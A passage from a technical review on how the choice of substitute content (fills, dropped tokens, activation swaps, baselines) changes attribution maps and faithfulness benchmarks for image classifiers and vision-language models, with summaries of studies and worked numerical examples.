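With the same settings, their method changed the labels of 95% of zebras and sorrels on an ordinary ResNet-50, but only 36% on a ResNet-50 made robust against small adversarial changes. They suggest that the settings didn't suit the robust network. Some of the fills may also have worked on the ordinary network by exploiting weaknesses that the robust one lacks. However, the method changed 94% of labels on another robust classifier, so the evidence is mixed. Running the finished images through an imitation of the ordinary network would help settle the question.

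## Replacing image content in transformers and vision-language models

A vision transformer processes an image as a set of patches, so a researcher can leave some of them out instead of choosing a substitute. The methods described so far all fill the region with something because a convolutional network needs a value at every pixel.

### Leaving patches out

A typical vision transformer cuts a 224×224-pixel image into 196 squares of 16×16 pixels. It turns each square into a token, a list of numbers that describes the patch and its position. The tokens then pass through layers of self-attention, which update each token with information from all the others:

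update of token i = Σ w(i, j) · v(j), where w(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / Σ exp(s(i, k))

Here v(j) is the information taken from token j, s(i, j) measures how relevant token j is to token i, and the sum in the denominator runs over all tokens k. The weights add up to 1 however many tokens there are. Suppose a token draws on three patches with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If an investigator drops the first patch, the other two weights become 0.6 and 0.4. If the investigator paints the patch black instead, it keeps its token and still receives some of the weight.

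Jain and colleagues drop tokens after the network has added position information, so the remaining patches keep theirs. They compared a small vision transformer with ResNet-50, which is similar in size, on 10,000 photographs. Blacking out half of each photograph pushed ResNet-50 towards labels such as "maze". When the researchers dropped the same share of tokens from the transformer, its predictions stayed spread over the classes about as evenly as before. When a label changed, the new one tended to be related to the old one. For a photograph of a flatworm, ResNet-50 predicted "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches were missing. The transformer either kept "flatworm" or switched to "sea slug".

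This comparison changes both the network and the way of removing patches. To separate the two effects, the researchers also tested the transformer with blacked-out patches. It still showed much less bias than ResNet-50, so some of the improvement comes from the transformer itself. Dropping the tokens instead reduced the bias further.

They also tested how this affects LIME's explanations. Across eight fill colours, the patches LIME ranked highest for ResNet-50 agreed only slightly more than randomly chosen patches would. The transformer's maps were identical every time, but only because dropping tokens involves no fill colour.

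In a second, more informative test, the researchers removed the patches ranked highest by each of four maps: the network's own, one from the same architecture trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, predictions changed at about the same rate with all four maps, so the test couldn't distinguish a real explanation from a random one. On the transformer, predictions changed fastest with its own map, followed by the map from the transformer trained from a different random start.

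Dropping tokens has practical limits. When a region's edge cuts through a patch, Jain and colleagues drop the whole patch, which removes slightly more than the region. A token also can't be partly dropped, so token dropping doesn't work with methods such as Meaningful Perturbation that search for a mask by adjusting it gradually.

### Whether a shortened sequence is unfamiliar

A standard vision transformer always receives all 196 patches in training, so an image with only 98 of them could be as out-of-distribution as one with black squares. To test this, Jain and colleagues retrained both the transformer and ResNet-50 with half of the patches removed at random. If missing patches had disrupted the original networks' predictions, the retrained networks should behave differently. ResNet-50's behavior changed a great deal, but the transformer's predictions switched about as often as before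 when patches were removed, and the researchers conclude that it doesn't need retraining.

This is encouraging but indirect evidence, because two networks can switch the same share of their predictions on different images. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) goes further and states that discarding tokens causes no missingness bias. It supports this with examples of partly masked images that transformers classify correctly and ResNet-50 does not. Jain and colleagues' measurements support the weaker claim that discarding tokens greatly reduces the bias.

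Even a network trained with missing patches may infer what is missing, because it learns to predict the class from the visible patches. This is close to averaging over the conditional distribution and has the same weakness. Dropping the tokens for one shrunken hippocampus may barely change the score while the other is still visible. The remaining tokens also keep their positions, so the shape of the gap can reveal what is missing, as it can with an inpainting mask.

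### Swapping tokens between two images

An investigator can also replace a transformer's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Before the first attention layer, swapping one patch's token for another's has the same effect as swapping the pixels. After that, each token also contains information from elsewhere in the image. Suppose the query image shows a dog on grass and the reference image shows a cat on a sofa. If the cat's tokens replace the dog's at a later layer, they may also contain information about the sofa, and the grass tokens may still contain information about the dog. Swapping feature cells in convolutional networks has the same problem, but the area each cell draws on grows gradually from layer to layer, whereas a single self-attention layer can draw on the whole image.

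In a vision-language model, which answers written questions about images, the mixing starts even earlier, because a vision encoder, usually a transformer itself, processes the image first. A language model then receives the resulting vision tokens together with the text tokens of the question. As it writes its answer, it uses stored information about the image at every layer. Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, replace that information at a single layer with the same layer's information from another image. They swap all the vision tokens at once, so they don't need to know which token belongs to which region, but the result shows which layers matter without identifying the important regions.

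The two images differ in one chosen respect, so a changed answer suggests which layer the model uses that kind of information in. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which has 28 layers.

| Task | Difference between the images | What counts as a change | Where the change rate peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising an object | A photograph with the object or a blank canvas | The answer becomes "no" | Layers 0–10, with some effect at almost every layer |
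| Counting | The number of objects | A different number | About layer 12 (87.4%) |
| Locating an object | The object's position | The predicted box fits the new position | Layer 18 (100%) |
| Reading text | The word shown | Different text | Layer 22 (92.8%) |

The location result is the strongest because the answer has to match the other image. In the counting and reading tests, any different answer counts as a change, including a wrong one caused by conflicting information. The recognition test uses a blank canvas, which removes the object along with everything else, so it doesn't really compare a single attribute.

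Replacing vision tokens might disrupt the model whatever the new tokens contain. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) provides a control by moving vision tokens between layers while keeping the image the same. The meaning of the output stayed almost identical, even when the layers were far apart. If the act of swapping tokens also causes little disruption in Shi and colleagues' experiments, the changed answers come from the other image's content.

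Shi and colleagues also dropped the vision tokens from a given layer onwards, which involves no second image. Dropping them from the last 8 layers reduced accuracy on TextVQA, which tests reading text in images, from 82.8% to 15.3%. Accuracy on CVBench, which tests spatial understanding, stayed at about 81% and fell to 69.1% only when they dropped the tokens from the last 12 layers. These results fit the peaks at layers 22 and 18.

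However, removing the vision tokens from one layer often had too little effect to be useful, while swapping them at one layer could change nearly every answer. The model can apparently use the other layers to recover missing information, but contradictory information at the right layer overrides what the others provide. A high change rate therefore shows that new content at that layer is enough to change the answer, not that the model needs the layer.

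Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, repeated the swaps on the same model with the same four kinds of image pair. They wanted a rough map of its layers before studying which ones reinforcement learning improves. Their measure is

change rate at layer k = share of questions whose answer differs after a swap at layer k

They conclude that simple recognition happens mainly in the first third of the layers, and that reading, locating and counting use the first two thirds, up to layer 18. This conflicts with Shi and colleagues' finding that reading peaks at layer 22.

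The procedure may explain the difference. Li and colleagues describe replacing the vision tokens' activations at one layer and then letting the computation continue normally. If the replacement carries forward, all later layers also receive the second image, and an early swap can change the answer even if the model doesn't read the word until layer 22. Shi and colleagues' version confines the swap to one layer, so it is better for finding where the model uses the information. Li and colleagues recommend comparing change rates between layers instead of treating them as absolute measures. They also interpret a high rate as a sign that a layer is necessary, but removing tokens from one layer has only a weak effect, which makes that interpretation doubtful.

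Swapping the vision tokens can also miss information that has already moved into the text tokens. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests this by giving Qwen3-VL-4B a corrupted image and copying in the text tokens' activations from a run with the original image. When the corrupted image was random noise, this restored the correct answer to 81.9% of recognition questions, 94.9% of questions about relations between objects and 95.8% of questions about location. The text tokens therefore hold much of the image information the model needs by the time it answers.

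### Noise, blanks and other images

The same experiment shows that the choice of corrupted image can matter. With a black or white image instead of noise, the recognition figure rose to 91.7%, while the other two figures changed by no more than about one point. The overall pattern held, but the study's description of the results as robust to the choice overlooks the gap of almost ten points in recognition. The similar results for black and white are only weak evidence of robustness, since both are uniform images with no content.

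Li and colleagues use a black image to test whether a model needs the picture to answer a question. Their vision score counts a question only if the model answers correctly with the real image and incorrectly with a black one. In one family of models, the score rose from 38% to 47% after supervised training and fell to 42% after reinforcement learning, although average accuracy on visual reasoning tests rose at both stages. The score excludes questions that the model can answer from the text alone, but it also excludes questions that the model guesses correctly with the black image. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random when given a black image would therefore lose about half the credit it should receive.

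Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) compared three substitutes for the input image in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into thousands of learned features, and selected features linked to spatial relations, unsafe requests and reading text. For 300 examples per feature, they kept the question the same, replaced the image and measured how far the feature's average activation fell in PaliGemma 2.

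| Features | Another image from the test set | Grey image | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Unsafe requests | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Reading text | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

Another image from the test set is a marginal substitute for the whole picture. It tests how much the feature depends on this particular image, and the drop is small because many of the other images also contain text or objects side by side. The grey image removes all such content, so it comes closer to testing whether the feature needs any image content. Noise adds a texture unlike any photograph's. Batra and colleagues write that the grey image was the most disruptive throughout, but noise had a larger effect for spatial features, so the ranking of the substitutes depends on the feature. These figures describe activations inside the model, which can fall without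 changing its answer.

### The average of many images

For a different experiment, tracing which parts of the model drive a feature, Batra and colleagues replaced every vision token with the same mean embedding. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token when it enters the language model. They averaged the embeddings of all the vision tokens from 256 images:

mean embedding = (sum of all vision-token embeddings in the 256 images) / (number of those tokens)

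They explain that this removes the image's content while preserving the statistics of the embeddings. It preserves their average but removes all their variation. If half the tokens were (3, 1) and half (−3, 1), the mean would be (0, 1), which matches none of them. The model also receives the same vector at every position, so the substitute has no layout.

The comparison therefore covers everything that distinguishes the image from a featureless average. A component could score highly because it responds to a particular object, or just because it responds to differences between patches. Batra and colleagues calculated the scores in two ways and found largely the same top components, but both calculations used the mean embedding, so their agreement doesn't test whether it is a suitable replacement. Using each of the 256 real images in turn as the replacement, then averaging the results, would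 avoid this artificial vector.

Another option is to fill each patch with its own mean colour. This removes texture and fine detail but leaves the rough layout, so a sunset might still look like a sunset. The resulting change in the model's output measures how much the model relies on detail within the patches, so a patch of plain sky will get almost no credit.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, present a method that could use any of these substitutes. They developed it mainly for language models but also tried it on vision transformers. It blends each component's value with its value from a second input:

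new value = α · (current value) + (1 − α) · (value from the second input)

With α = 0.75, a current value of 0.8 and a second value of 0.4 combine to give 0.7. In each round of training, the method draws a random budget k and sets the α values so that they sum to k, with higher values for components with higher scores. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original output. This produces one ranking that works for many budgets, whereas earlier mask-learning methods need a new mask for each. But the ranking still depends on the second input. If that input keeps each patch's mean colour, a model that uses only colour could preserve its output under any ranking.

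### Paired images that differ in one respect

A carefully chosen second image narrows the question much further. Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, use pairs such as a puppy lying on grass and a goat lying on grass. They give the model the goat picture and ask whether it shows a puppy or a goat. They then copy in activations from a run with the puppy picture, one component at a time, and calculate

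restoration = P(puppy) after copying − P(puppy) before copying

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.6, that component restores 0.5. Both pictures show an animal on grass, so a component that only detects grass should restore little.

Golovanevsky and colleagues tested this on two vision-language models, BLIP and LLaVA, with 500 examples for each of three datasets. The paired images differed in the subject, action or object of a scene, in an object's state, or in a facial expression. The researchers compared these pairs with Gaussian noise, which earlier work on BLIP had used as the substitute. With noise, only the last of the multilayer perceptrons (the processing blocks that follow attention) appeared important, while with the paired images the middle ones did. They prefer the pairs because other studies also found the middle layers important, and because swapping words in the question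 gave similar patterns. This agreement makes the result plausible, but none of these comparisons has a known correct answer.

The pairs are also less exact than the description suggests, because the puppy and the goat come from separate photographs and the backgrounds can differ. The researchers argue that this matters little, because vision transformers can recognise objects in varied surroundings. A further test provides better evidence. They used Stable Diffusion to inpaint the changed part of the original photograph, for example turning the sand under a seated man into a chair. The pattern across layers was very similar, which suggests that differences in background didn't produce it. Some of the generated images failed, though, with extra fingers or unintended changes.

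The analysis covers only questions that the models answered correctly. On the dataset of subjects, actions and objects, BLIP answered only 16.1% of questions correctly when the exact wording was required, so the results may not apply to the cases where it fails. As with any contrasting class, the choice of partner also affects which features are tested, and a kitten would test different ones from a goat.

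## How much the explanation changes with the substitute

Someone who compares a puppy with a kitten instead of a goat is deliberately asking a different question. Most substitutes are chosen with less thought, and many are just software defaults, but even small changes can affect the explanation. In the bird-part swaps, using a different photograph of the same species sometimes moved the first edit. Several groups have measured the substitute's effect directly by changing only the substitute and keeping the model and images fixed.

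### Hiding superpixels with a colour

By default, LIME hides a superpixel by filling it with its own mean colour. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, show how this can fail on a photograph of a husky, which a classifier gave an 83% probability of "Eskimo dog". Filling every superpixel but one with its mean colour lowered the probability only to 77%, while filling the same superpixels with black lowered it to 9%. The classifier still recognised the dog in the mosaic of mean colours, so LIME would have had almost no change in score to explain.

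They then tested 100 photographs on Inception v3, a convolutional network. They divided each photograph into between 5 and 40 superpixels, hid a random selection and calculated

error = average of (original probability − probability after hiding)²

for the class that the network had originally ranked first. They tried 20 random selections for each number of hidden superpixels and eight colourings: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each superpixel, and each superpixel's mean colour. Seven of the eight produced similar curves. The mean colour changed the predictions least, and the gap grew as the superpixels got smaller, because a small patch of a photograph is nearly one colour to begin with. Sokol and Flach advise against using it.

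The advice assumes that a larger change means better hiding, but missingness bias may cause part of the change under black or pink. The curves average over random selections, so their similarity doesn't mean that the seven colourings would produce similar maps. In Jain and colleagues' test, LIME's maps for ResNet-50 depended heavily on the fill colour.

### No best baseline for tables

Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar comparison on tabular data. They used five datasets, including spam emails, credit card transactions and criminal defendants' records, and four attribution methods. Each method compared a record with one of six baselines:

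- a constant, such as zero
- the average of a sample of training records
- a blurred copy of the record
- a copy with Gaussian noise
- random values from each feature's whole range
- the most distant record in the data

To grade the results, they replaced the features with the highest attributions with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score fell. F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. No baseline was consistently best. Two of the six, random values from the whole range and the most distant record, often did little better than a random baseline, and the other four were competitive with each other. On the credit card data, all six did equally well.

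Haug and colleagues suggest that attributions improve as the baseline gets closer to the distribution of the data, but they leave testing this to later work. They also note that an earlier study of images found random values competitive, so a ranking of baselines from one kind of data may not hold for another.

The test of these attributions used noise as a substitute, and a different substitute might have favoured other baselines. The most popular tests of attribution maps for images have the same problem, because they also replace pixels.

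### Deletion and insertion rankings

The deletion score, which Agarwal and Nguyen used to grade inpainted maps, is the average class score as a substitute replaces pixels in order of importance. The insertion score starts from an image made entirely of the substitute and restores pixels in the same order:

insertion = average over k of f(substitute image with the top k pixels restored)

A good map should have a low deletion score and a high insertion score. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) calculated deletion scores for over 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 and more than 2,000 photographs. They repeated the test with 11 substitutes, including single colours, random noise, shuffled pixels and images with scrambled spatial frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed so much between substitutes that a researcher could favour a method just by choosing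 the substitute.

Insertion rankings were much steadier on the same network. On a vision transformer they varied somewhat more, and the deletion rankings were as unreliable as before.

Picard and colleagues think insertion's rankings stay steady for a reason that should not count in its favour. An insertion test starts with an image that contains only the substitute, which is far out-of-distribution. They found that, on average, 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, whereas most of the deletion score comes from fewer steps, on images still close to the training data. They conclude that insertion mainly favours maps that quickly return the image to something close to the training data. Such maps could score well with any substitute, whether or not they describe how the model treats ordinary photographs.

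This is plausible, but the 80% figure partly reflects how the two curves accumulate. Suppose the class score falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 during deletion and rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 during insertion. The area under the deletion curve reaches 80% of its total after 55% of the steps, and the area under the insertion curve does so after 89%. Insertion's 80% therefore includes nearly all the heavily altered images, even though the first half of the steps contributes only a quarter of the total. The share that counts as out-of-distribution thus depends on the chosen cutoff. The broader warning still holds, because rankings can agree across substitutes and all be wrong in the same way.

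### The best order for two pixels

Picard and colleagues also show that the problem extends beyond neural networks. Even for a weighted sum, the substitute determines which map gets the best deletion score.

Suppose the model is f = 2x₁ + x₂ and the image is (0.4, 0.7), so the score is 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The table shows the sum of the scores after the first and second replacements, where a lower sum is better. For noise, which is uniform between 0 and 1, it uses averages.

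| Substitute | Pixel 1 first | Pixel 2 first | Better order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.7 + 0 = 0.7 | 0.8 + 0 = 0.8 | Pixel 1 first |
| Original value plus noise | 2.5 + 3.0 = 5.5 | 2.0 + 3.0 = 5.0 | Pixel 2 first |
| Noise instead of the original value | 1.7 + 1.5 = 3.2 | 1.3 + 1.5 = 2.8 | Pixel 2 first |

In a linear model, blackening a pixel subtracts its weight times its value from the output, so the pixel with the largest product should be blackened first. Picard and colleagues prove that several methods, including occlusion and RISE, produce this order for such a model.

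When noise is added to the original value, disturbing the pixel with the lowest weight first gives the lowest deletion score, because the noise averages +½ and so raises the score by half the pixel's weight on average. They get the sign wrong and state that the pixel with the highest weight should be disturbed first. That would make saliency maps the best possible, since they rank a linear model's pixels by weight. In the example, the saliency order gets a deletion score of 5.5 and the reverse order gets 5.0.

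Their experiments replace pixels with noise instead of adding it, which leads to a third rule. If the substitute has an average value of b, the best order for a linear model follows

weight × (pixel value − b)

from highest to lowest. Pixel 2 goes first here because it is brighter than the average noise, while pixel 1 is darker.

The corrected result still supports the main conclusion, since black and noise favour different orders. The expression above is exactly what occlusion measures when it uses the same substitute as the test, so for a linear model, no map can do better on the test than one made with that substitute.

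### Removing information and staying in distribution

Picard and colleagues propose that a good substitute should remove the information in the pixels it replaces and leave an image that isn't too far out of distribution.

They measure removal by how far the model's logits, its raw class scores, fall as the substitute spreads across the image. For the other requirement, they compare the altered image x′ with the training images t:

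distance = smallest ‖h(x′) − h(t)‖ over all training images t

Here h(x) is the list of features the model computes for an image, so a small distance means that the model was trained on something similar.

None of the 11 substitutes met both requirements. Those that lowered the logits most also moved the images furthest from the training data.

Picard and colleagues argue that inpainting doesn't avoid this trade-off, even though it can produce realistic images. Their example is a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct map ranks the snow first, but the inpainter replaces the snow with more snow, so the classifier's score stays high and the map gets a poor grade. In another example, a scattered mask and a more structured one led a diffusion model to rebuild much the same picture, so two very different maps would get similar deletion scores.

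Like the repainted rose hips, these examples show that the danger is real, but they don't show how common it is. Picard and colleagues didn't include an inpainter among the 11 substitutes they measured, so their trade-off curve doesn't cover inpainting.

Their measure of removal also combines information left from the covered object with evidence that the substitute itself adds for some class. ResNet-50 confidently assigned classes to several images that contained only a substitute, and Picard and colleagues count this as remaining information, although random noise covering a dog contains no information about the dog. A patch from a cat photograph would also remove the dog completely, but it could still score badly on this measure because it would raise the logit for "cat".

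### A blank image for each model

Their own solution starts from the observation that an image that looks empty to a person may not be empty to a model. They generate a separate blank for each model by searching for the image that minimises

‖h(x)‖²

where h(x) is the output of the layer before the last. If every value there is zero, the last layer has nothing to work with except its own built-in constants. To keep the result somewhat like a photograph, the program fixes the strength of each spatial frequency at its average in the dataset and adjusts only the phases, which determine how the waves line up. The blanks for nine models looked very different from each other. Each model uses the same blank for every photograph, so the blank can't put the husky's snow back.

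This substitute balanced the two requirements better than the others did, but the search that produced it strongly favoured it on both. The search drives the model's features towards zero, which almost guarantees low logits and also limits the distance. For example, if the training image with the weakest response had features (0.3, 0.4), a perfect blank, with all features at zero, would be only 0.5 away from it. These guarantees apply to an image made entirely of the blank, but most steps of a deletion test mix the blank with pieces of a photograph. A better balance also doesn't prove that the substitute gives better rankings. Proving that would require a model whose important pixels are already known.

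Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, keep the ordinary substitutes and correct the scores instead. They multiply the class probability of each altered image by an inlier score:

inlier score = (c(x′) − c(grey)) / (c(x) − c(grey)), limited to between 0 and 1

Here c is the highest similarity between an image's features and any class. If c is 0.8 for the original, 0.2 for an all-grey image and 0.5 for the altered one, the inlier score is 0.5, which reduces an overconfident probability of 0.9 to 0.45. Qiu and colleagues apply this correction to RISE, occlusion and LIME, and also to the deletion score. They doubt that inpainting solves the problem, because an image that looks plausible to people may still be out-of-distribution.

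Their correction can wrongly treat a successful removal as an unreliable image. The inlier score falls when an image resembles no class, which can happen because the image is strange or because the object has been removed.

### A score that cancels part of the disagreement

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (2024), Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff looked for a way to grade maps that would give the same ranking with any substitute. Their opening example ranks three methods that work backwards through the network: saliency; integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a baseline and the image; and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back from layer to layer.

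| Substitute | Replaced first | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches from training images | Most important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |
| Patches from training images | Least important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | Most important | LRP | Saliency | Integrated gradients |
| Diffusion inpainting | Least important | Integrated gradients | LRP | Saliency |

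Replacing the most important parts first is the deletion test. Replacing the least important first produces the same images as insertion, in reverse order.

The full experiment ranked six attribution methods and a random map on 100 photographs, using 40 setups that combined five substitutes, four numbers of superpixels and two versions of ResNet-50. The 40 setups produced 17 different deletion rankings and 23 different insertion rankings.

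Blücher and colleagues trace much of this to the score of the random map, R, which is the average probability of the original class as random superpixels disappear. The best possible map can improve on R by at most R in the deletion test and 1 − R in the insertion test. If a harsh substitute gives an R of 0.2, good and bad deletion scores have to fit into a narrow range, while insertion has a range of 0.8. Adding the two improvements cancels R:

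(R − deletion) + (insertion − R) = insertion − deletion

Under this measure, called the symmetric relevance gain, a random map always scores 0. The 40 setups produced only 7 different rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring methods near the bottom. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 under deletion and 0.0128 under insertion, both measured relative to the random map.

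The choice of substitute affected R the most, with a typical spread of 0.188, against 0.074 for the number of superpixels, 0.055 for the model and 0.037 for the superpixels' shape. The model's training also mattered. Of two ResNet-50s, only the one trained on heavily altered images still recognised photographs with many uniform patches. This fits Picard and colleagues' view that whether a substitute counts as blank depends on the model.

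With the harshest substitutes, the random map beat established methods. A likely reason, given in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022), is that isolated pixels can lower the score by making the image out-of-distribution. A random map scatters its pixels, so it may lower the score a lot without finding anything important.

Researchers still combine the insertion and deletion scores. *Learn to Rank* (2026) reports insertion minus deletion, averaged over black, mean-colour and blurred substitutes. Averaging prevents one substitute from deciding the result, but it also hides any disagreement among the three.

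### Where the two studies disagree

Picard and colleagues retested the combined score with 10 substitutes and 12 attribution methods and found it as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference from Blücher and colleagues' results to that study's substitutes, none of which removes much information by Picard and colleagues' standards. The number of methods may also have contributed. Seven maps can be ranked in 5,040 ways and twelve in about 479 million, so near-ties have far more chances to change the ranking.

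The two-pixel model shows that the combined score can't remove the problem entirely. A map that ranks pixel 1 first gets 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1 when the original values are replaced with black, but 2.8 − 3.2 = −0.4 when they are replaced with noise. The subtraction cancels the random map's score, but the substitute still affects which pixel matters more. Picard and colleagues are therefore right in principle. However, the drop from 17 and 23 rankings to 7 shows that the random map's score caused much of the disagreement in the 40 setups.

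Blücher and colleagues' results also show the advantage of matching substitutes. They calculated Shapley values with four substitutes and graded each set of maps with all four. Maps graded with the substitute used to make them always came first or within 0.002 of first. Under grading with a simple inpainter, maps made with the same inpainter scored 0.47 and maps made with the dataset's mean colour scored 0.40. Even the mismatched maps beat LRP, which scored 0.35, so matching affected the scores but didn't determine the whole ranking.

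The more basic disagreement is about what it means when a model still recognises an image after much of it has been replaced. Blücher and colleagues take a high R to show that the altered images are reliable, whereas Picard and colleagues would see high scores as a sign that the substitute has failed to remove the content. The husky's probability of 77% under mean colours would therefore count in favour of that substitute on the first reading and against it on the second.

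Each reading is right in some cases. If a few random patches disappear from a photograph of a dog, a good classifier should still recognise the dog from what remains. If nearly everything is covered and the score hardly changes, the substitute has probably preserved the content. R averages over both situations, so it also rewards restoring content that should be gone, as the earlier tests of inpainters did.

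Diffusion inpainting had the highest R in Blücher and colleagues' tests, but that is weak evidence that it is a good substitute. Their test on a vision transformer is better evidence. The model's internal features for the remaining patches were similar whether they inpainted the missing patches or dropped their tokens, which suggests that the inpainted content didn't disturb the model much. This doesn't resolve the objection about the husky's snow, because a model could also infer the missing snow from the patches that remain.

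The two positions differ largely over whether to use conditional or marginal substitutes. Blücher and colleagues want to know what the model can still predict from the rest of the image, so content that fits the surroundings is an advantage. Picard and colleagues want to remove the original evidence regardless of what surrounds it, and they reject current inpainters for evaluating explanation maps.

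### Choosing settings to favour a method

If reasonable substitutes give different rankings, a researcher can pick the substitute that makes a favoured method win. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this on purpose in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, using the deletion test to compare LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. On handwritten digits, saliency came first when they replaced pixels with noise, and LRP came first when they used blur.

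They then searched 18 combinations of common settings for the one that most improved one method's score relative to the other two. The settings were the substitute (blur or one of two kinds of noise), the number of pixels to replace at each step (three options), and whether to rescale the maps first. On small chest X-rays labelled for pneumonia, each of the three methods won under some combination. Lower scores are better, and scores are comparable only within a row.

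| Settings | LRP | Saliency | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| Chosen to favour LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Chosen to favour saliency | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
| Chosen to favour KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

The search didn't always succeed, since saliency stayed first on ordinary photographs and pictures of clothing whichever method the settings were meant to favour. Some of the X-ray margins are also tiny, such as KernelSHAP's lead of 0.40 over saliency. But a research paper's table usually shows only which method came first under one combination, so a reader can't tell whether the other 17 would have put the same method first.

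As a remedy, Wickstrøm and colleagues rank the methods under every combination and average the ranks. On their scale, the best of three methods gets 0, the middle one 0.33 and the worst 0.67. Averaged over four datasets, LRP got 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. Three methods with identical performance would average 0.33 each, so these scores barely separate LRP from KernelSHAP, and the ranks varied widely between settings. This result is less misleading than a clear winner under one setting. The researcher still decides which settings to include, and adding several versions of a substitute that favours one method would tilt the average towards it.

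Averaging also assumes that all the settings are meant to measure the same thing. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that many aren't. They separate three choices in a test of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They prove that a test of sufficiency and a test of necessity can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, that definition of faithfulness leaves these choices open, and the explanation's purpose has to justify them.

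A hospital that wants to know whether a classifier responds to a tumour has a reason to replace the tumour with healthy tissue, and a good score with scrambled frequencies doesn't make up for a bad one with healthy tissue. If researchers name the substitute and explain their choice before they see any scores, they also can't choose one afterwards because it scored well.

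## Checking that an effect comes from the region and not from the replacement

Even a well-chosen replacement can change a score for reasons unrelated to the region it replaces. If healthy tissue replaces a tumour and the disease score falls, the classifier may have relied on the tumour, but it may also have reacted to a seam or an odd texture left by a generator. If the score doesn't fall, part of the tumour may still be in the image. A few checks can separate these explanations, and it makes sense to start with those that take the least work.

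### Inspecting the composite

Looking at the altered image reveals seams, impossible anatomy and changes in the wrong place. *Discriminative Attribution from Counterfactuals* (2021) warns that copying features from real images can leave more artefacts than generating them. In *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023), people tried to tell edited images from real ones. If they are right only half the time, they are guessing and can see no flaw in the edit. For medical scans, the viewers should be specialists, like the cardiologist who spotted the double ventricle wall.

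Subtracting the original image from the composite shows whether anything changed outside the region. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026), which uses a diffusion model to remove objects from photographs, rejects any edit that changes more than 20% of the pixels. A composite can pass both checks and still contain traces of the edit that affect the classifier.

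### Confirming that the feature is gone

An effect near zero doesn't show that a region is unimportant if the fill has restored the feature, as LaMa did with the rose hips. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) removes one kind of object from each photograph, uses an automatic classifier to confirm that it is gone, and then has people check every image that passes. The checking model should not be the classifier under test, because a tumour that the classifier overlooks would then count as removed.

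*Counterfactual Tests* also checks that the right object changed. A pair of models outlines the named object, and a program keeps the edit only if at least half of the changed pixels lie on that object. Only 36% of 8,000 candidates from one dataset and 41% of 6,000 from another passed all the filters. Three people then judged 60 of the surviving pairs, and 93.3% of their judgments confirmed the removal.

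An edit can also change more than the intended attribute. *SUB* (2025) generated images of birds with unusual attributes and asked people whether each image they saw showed the new attribute and whether the rest of the bird had changed noticeably. It dropped any attribute that people confirmed in fewer than 90% of the images.

Researchers should discard failed edits before looking at the scores. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) exclude images where the removal failed or damaged other content, and also images where it barely changed the score. The second exclusion suits their study of how a visual cue's influence spreads through a network's layers, but it would inflate an estimate of the average effect. If a region has an effect of 0.4 in half of the images and 0 in the other half, the average is 0.2, but excluding the images with no effect would raise it to 0.4.

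### Swapping in content of the same class

A researcher can estimate how much of an effect comes from the swap itself by repeating the swap with content of the same class as the original region. For example, the researcher replaces a diseased region with healthy tissue in one composite and with another patient's diseased tissue in a second, using the same borders and software. Both swaps create seams and replace one person's anatomy with another's, but only the first removes the disease.

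In an invented example, a classifier gives a patient's scan a disease score of 0.90, and an investigator replaces the left hippocampus ten times.

| Source of the tissue | Scores after replacement | Mean | Mean drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five healthy people | 0.50, 0.55, 0.45, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Five other patients | 0.80, 0.70, 0.75, 0.85, 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

effect of healthy rather than diseased content = 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25

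The score would have dropped by about 0.15 even without a change from diseased to healthy tissue. The scores in each row have a standard deviation of about 0.08, so the difference of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.13 to 0.37. The interval accounts for variation between references for this one scan, but not for differences between patients.

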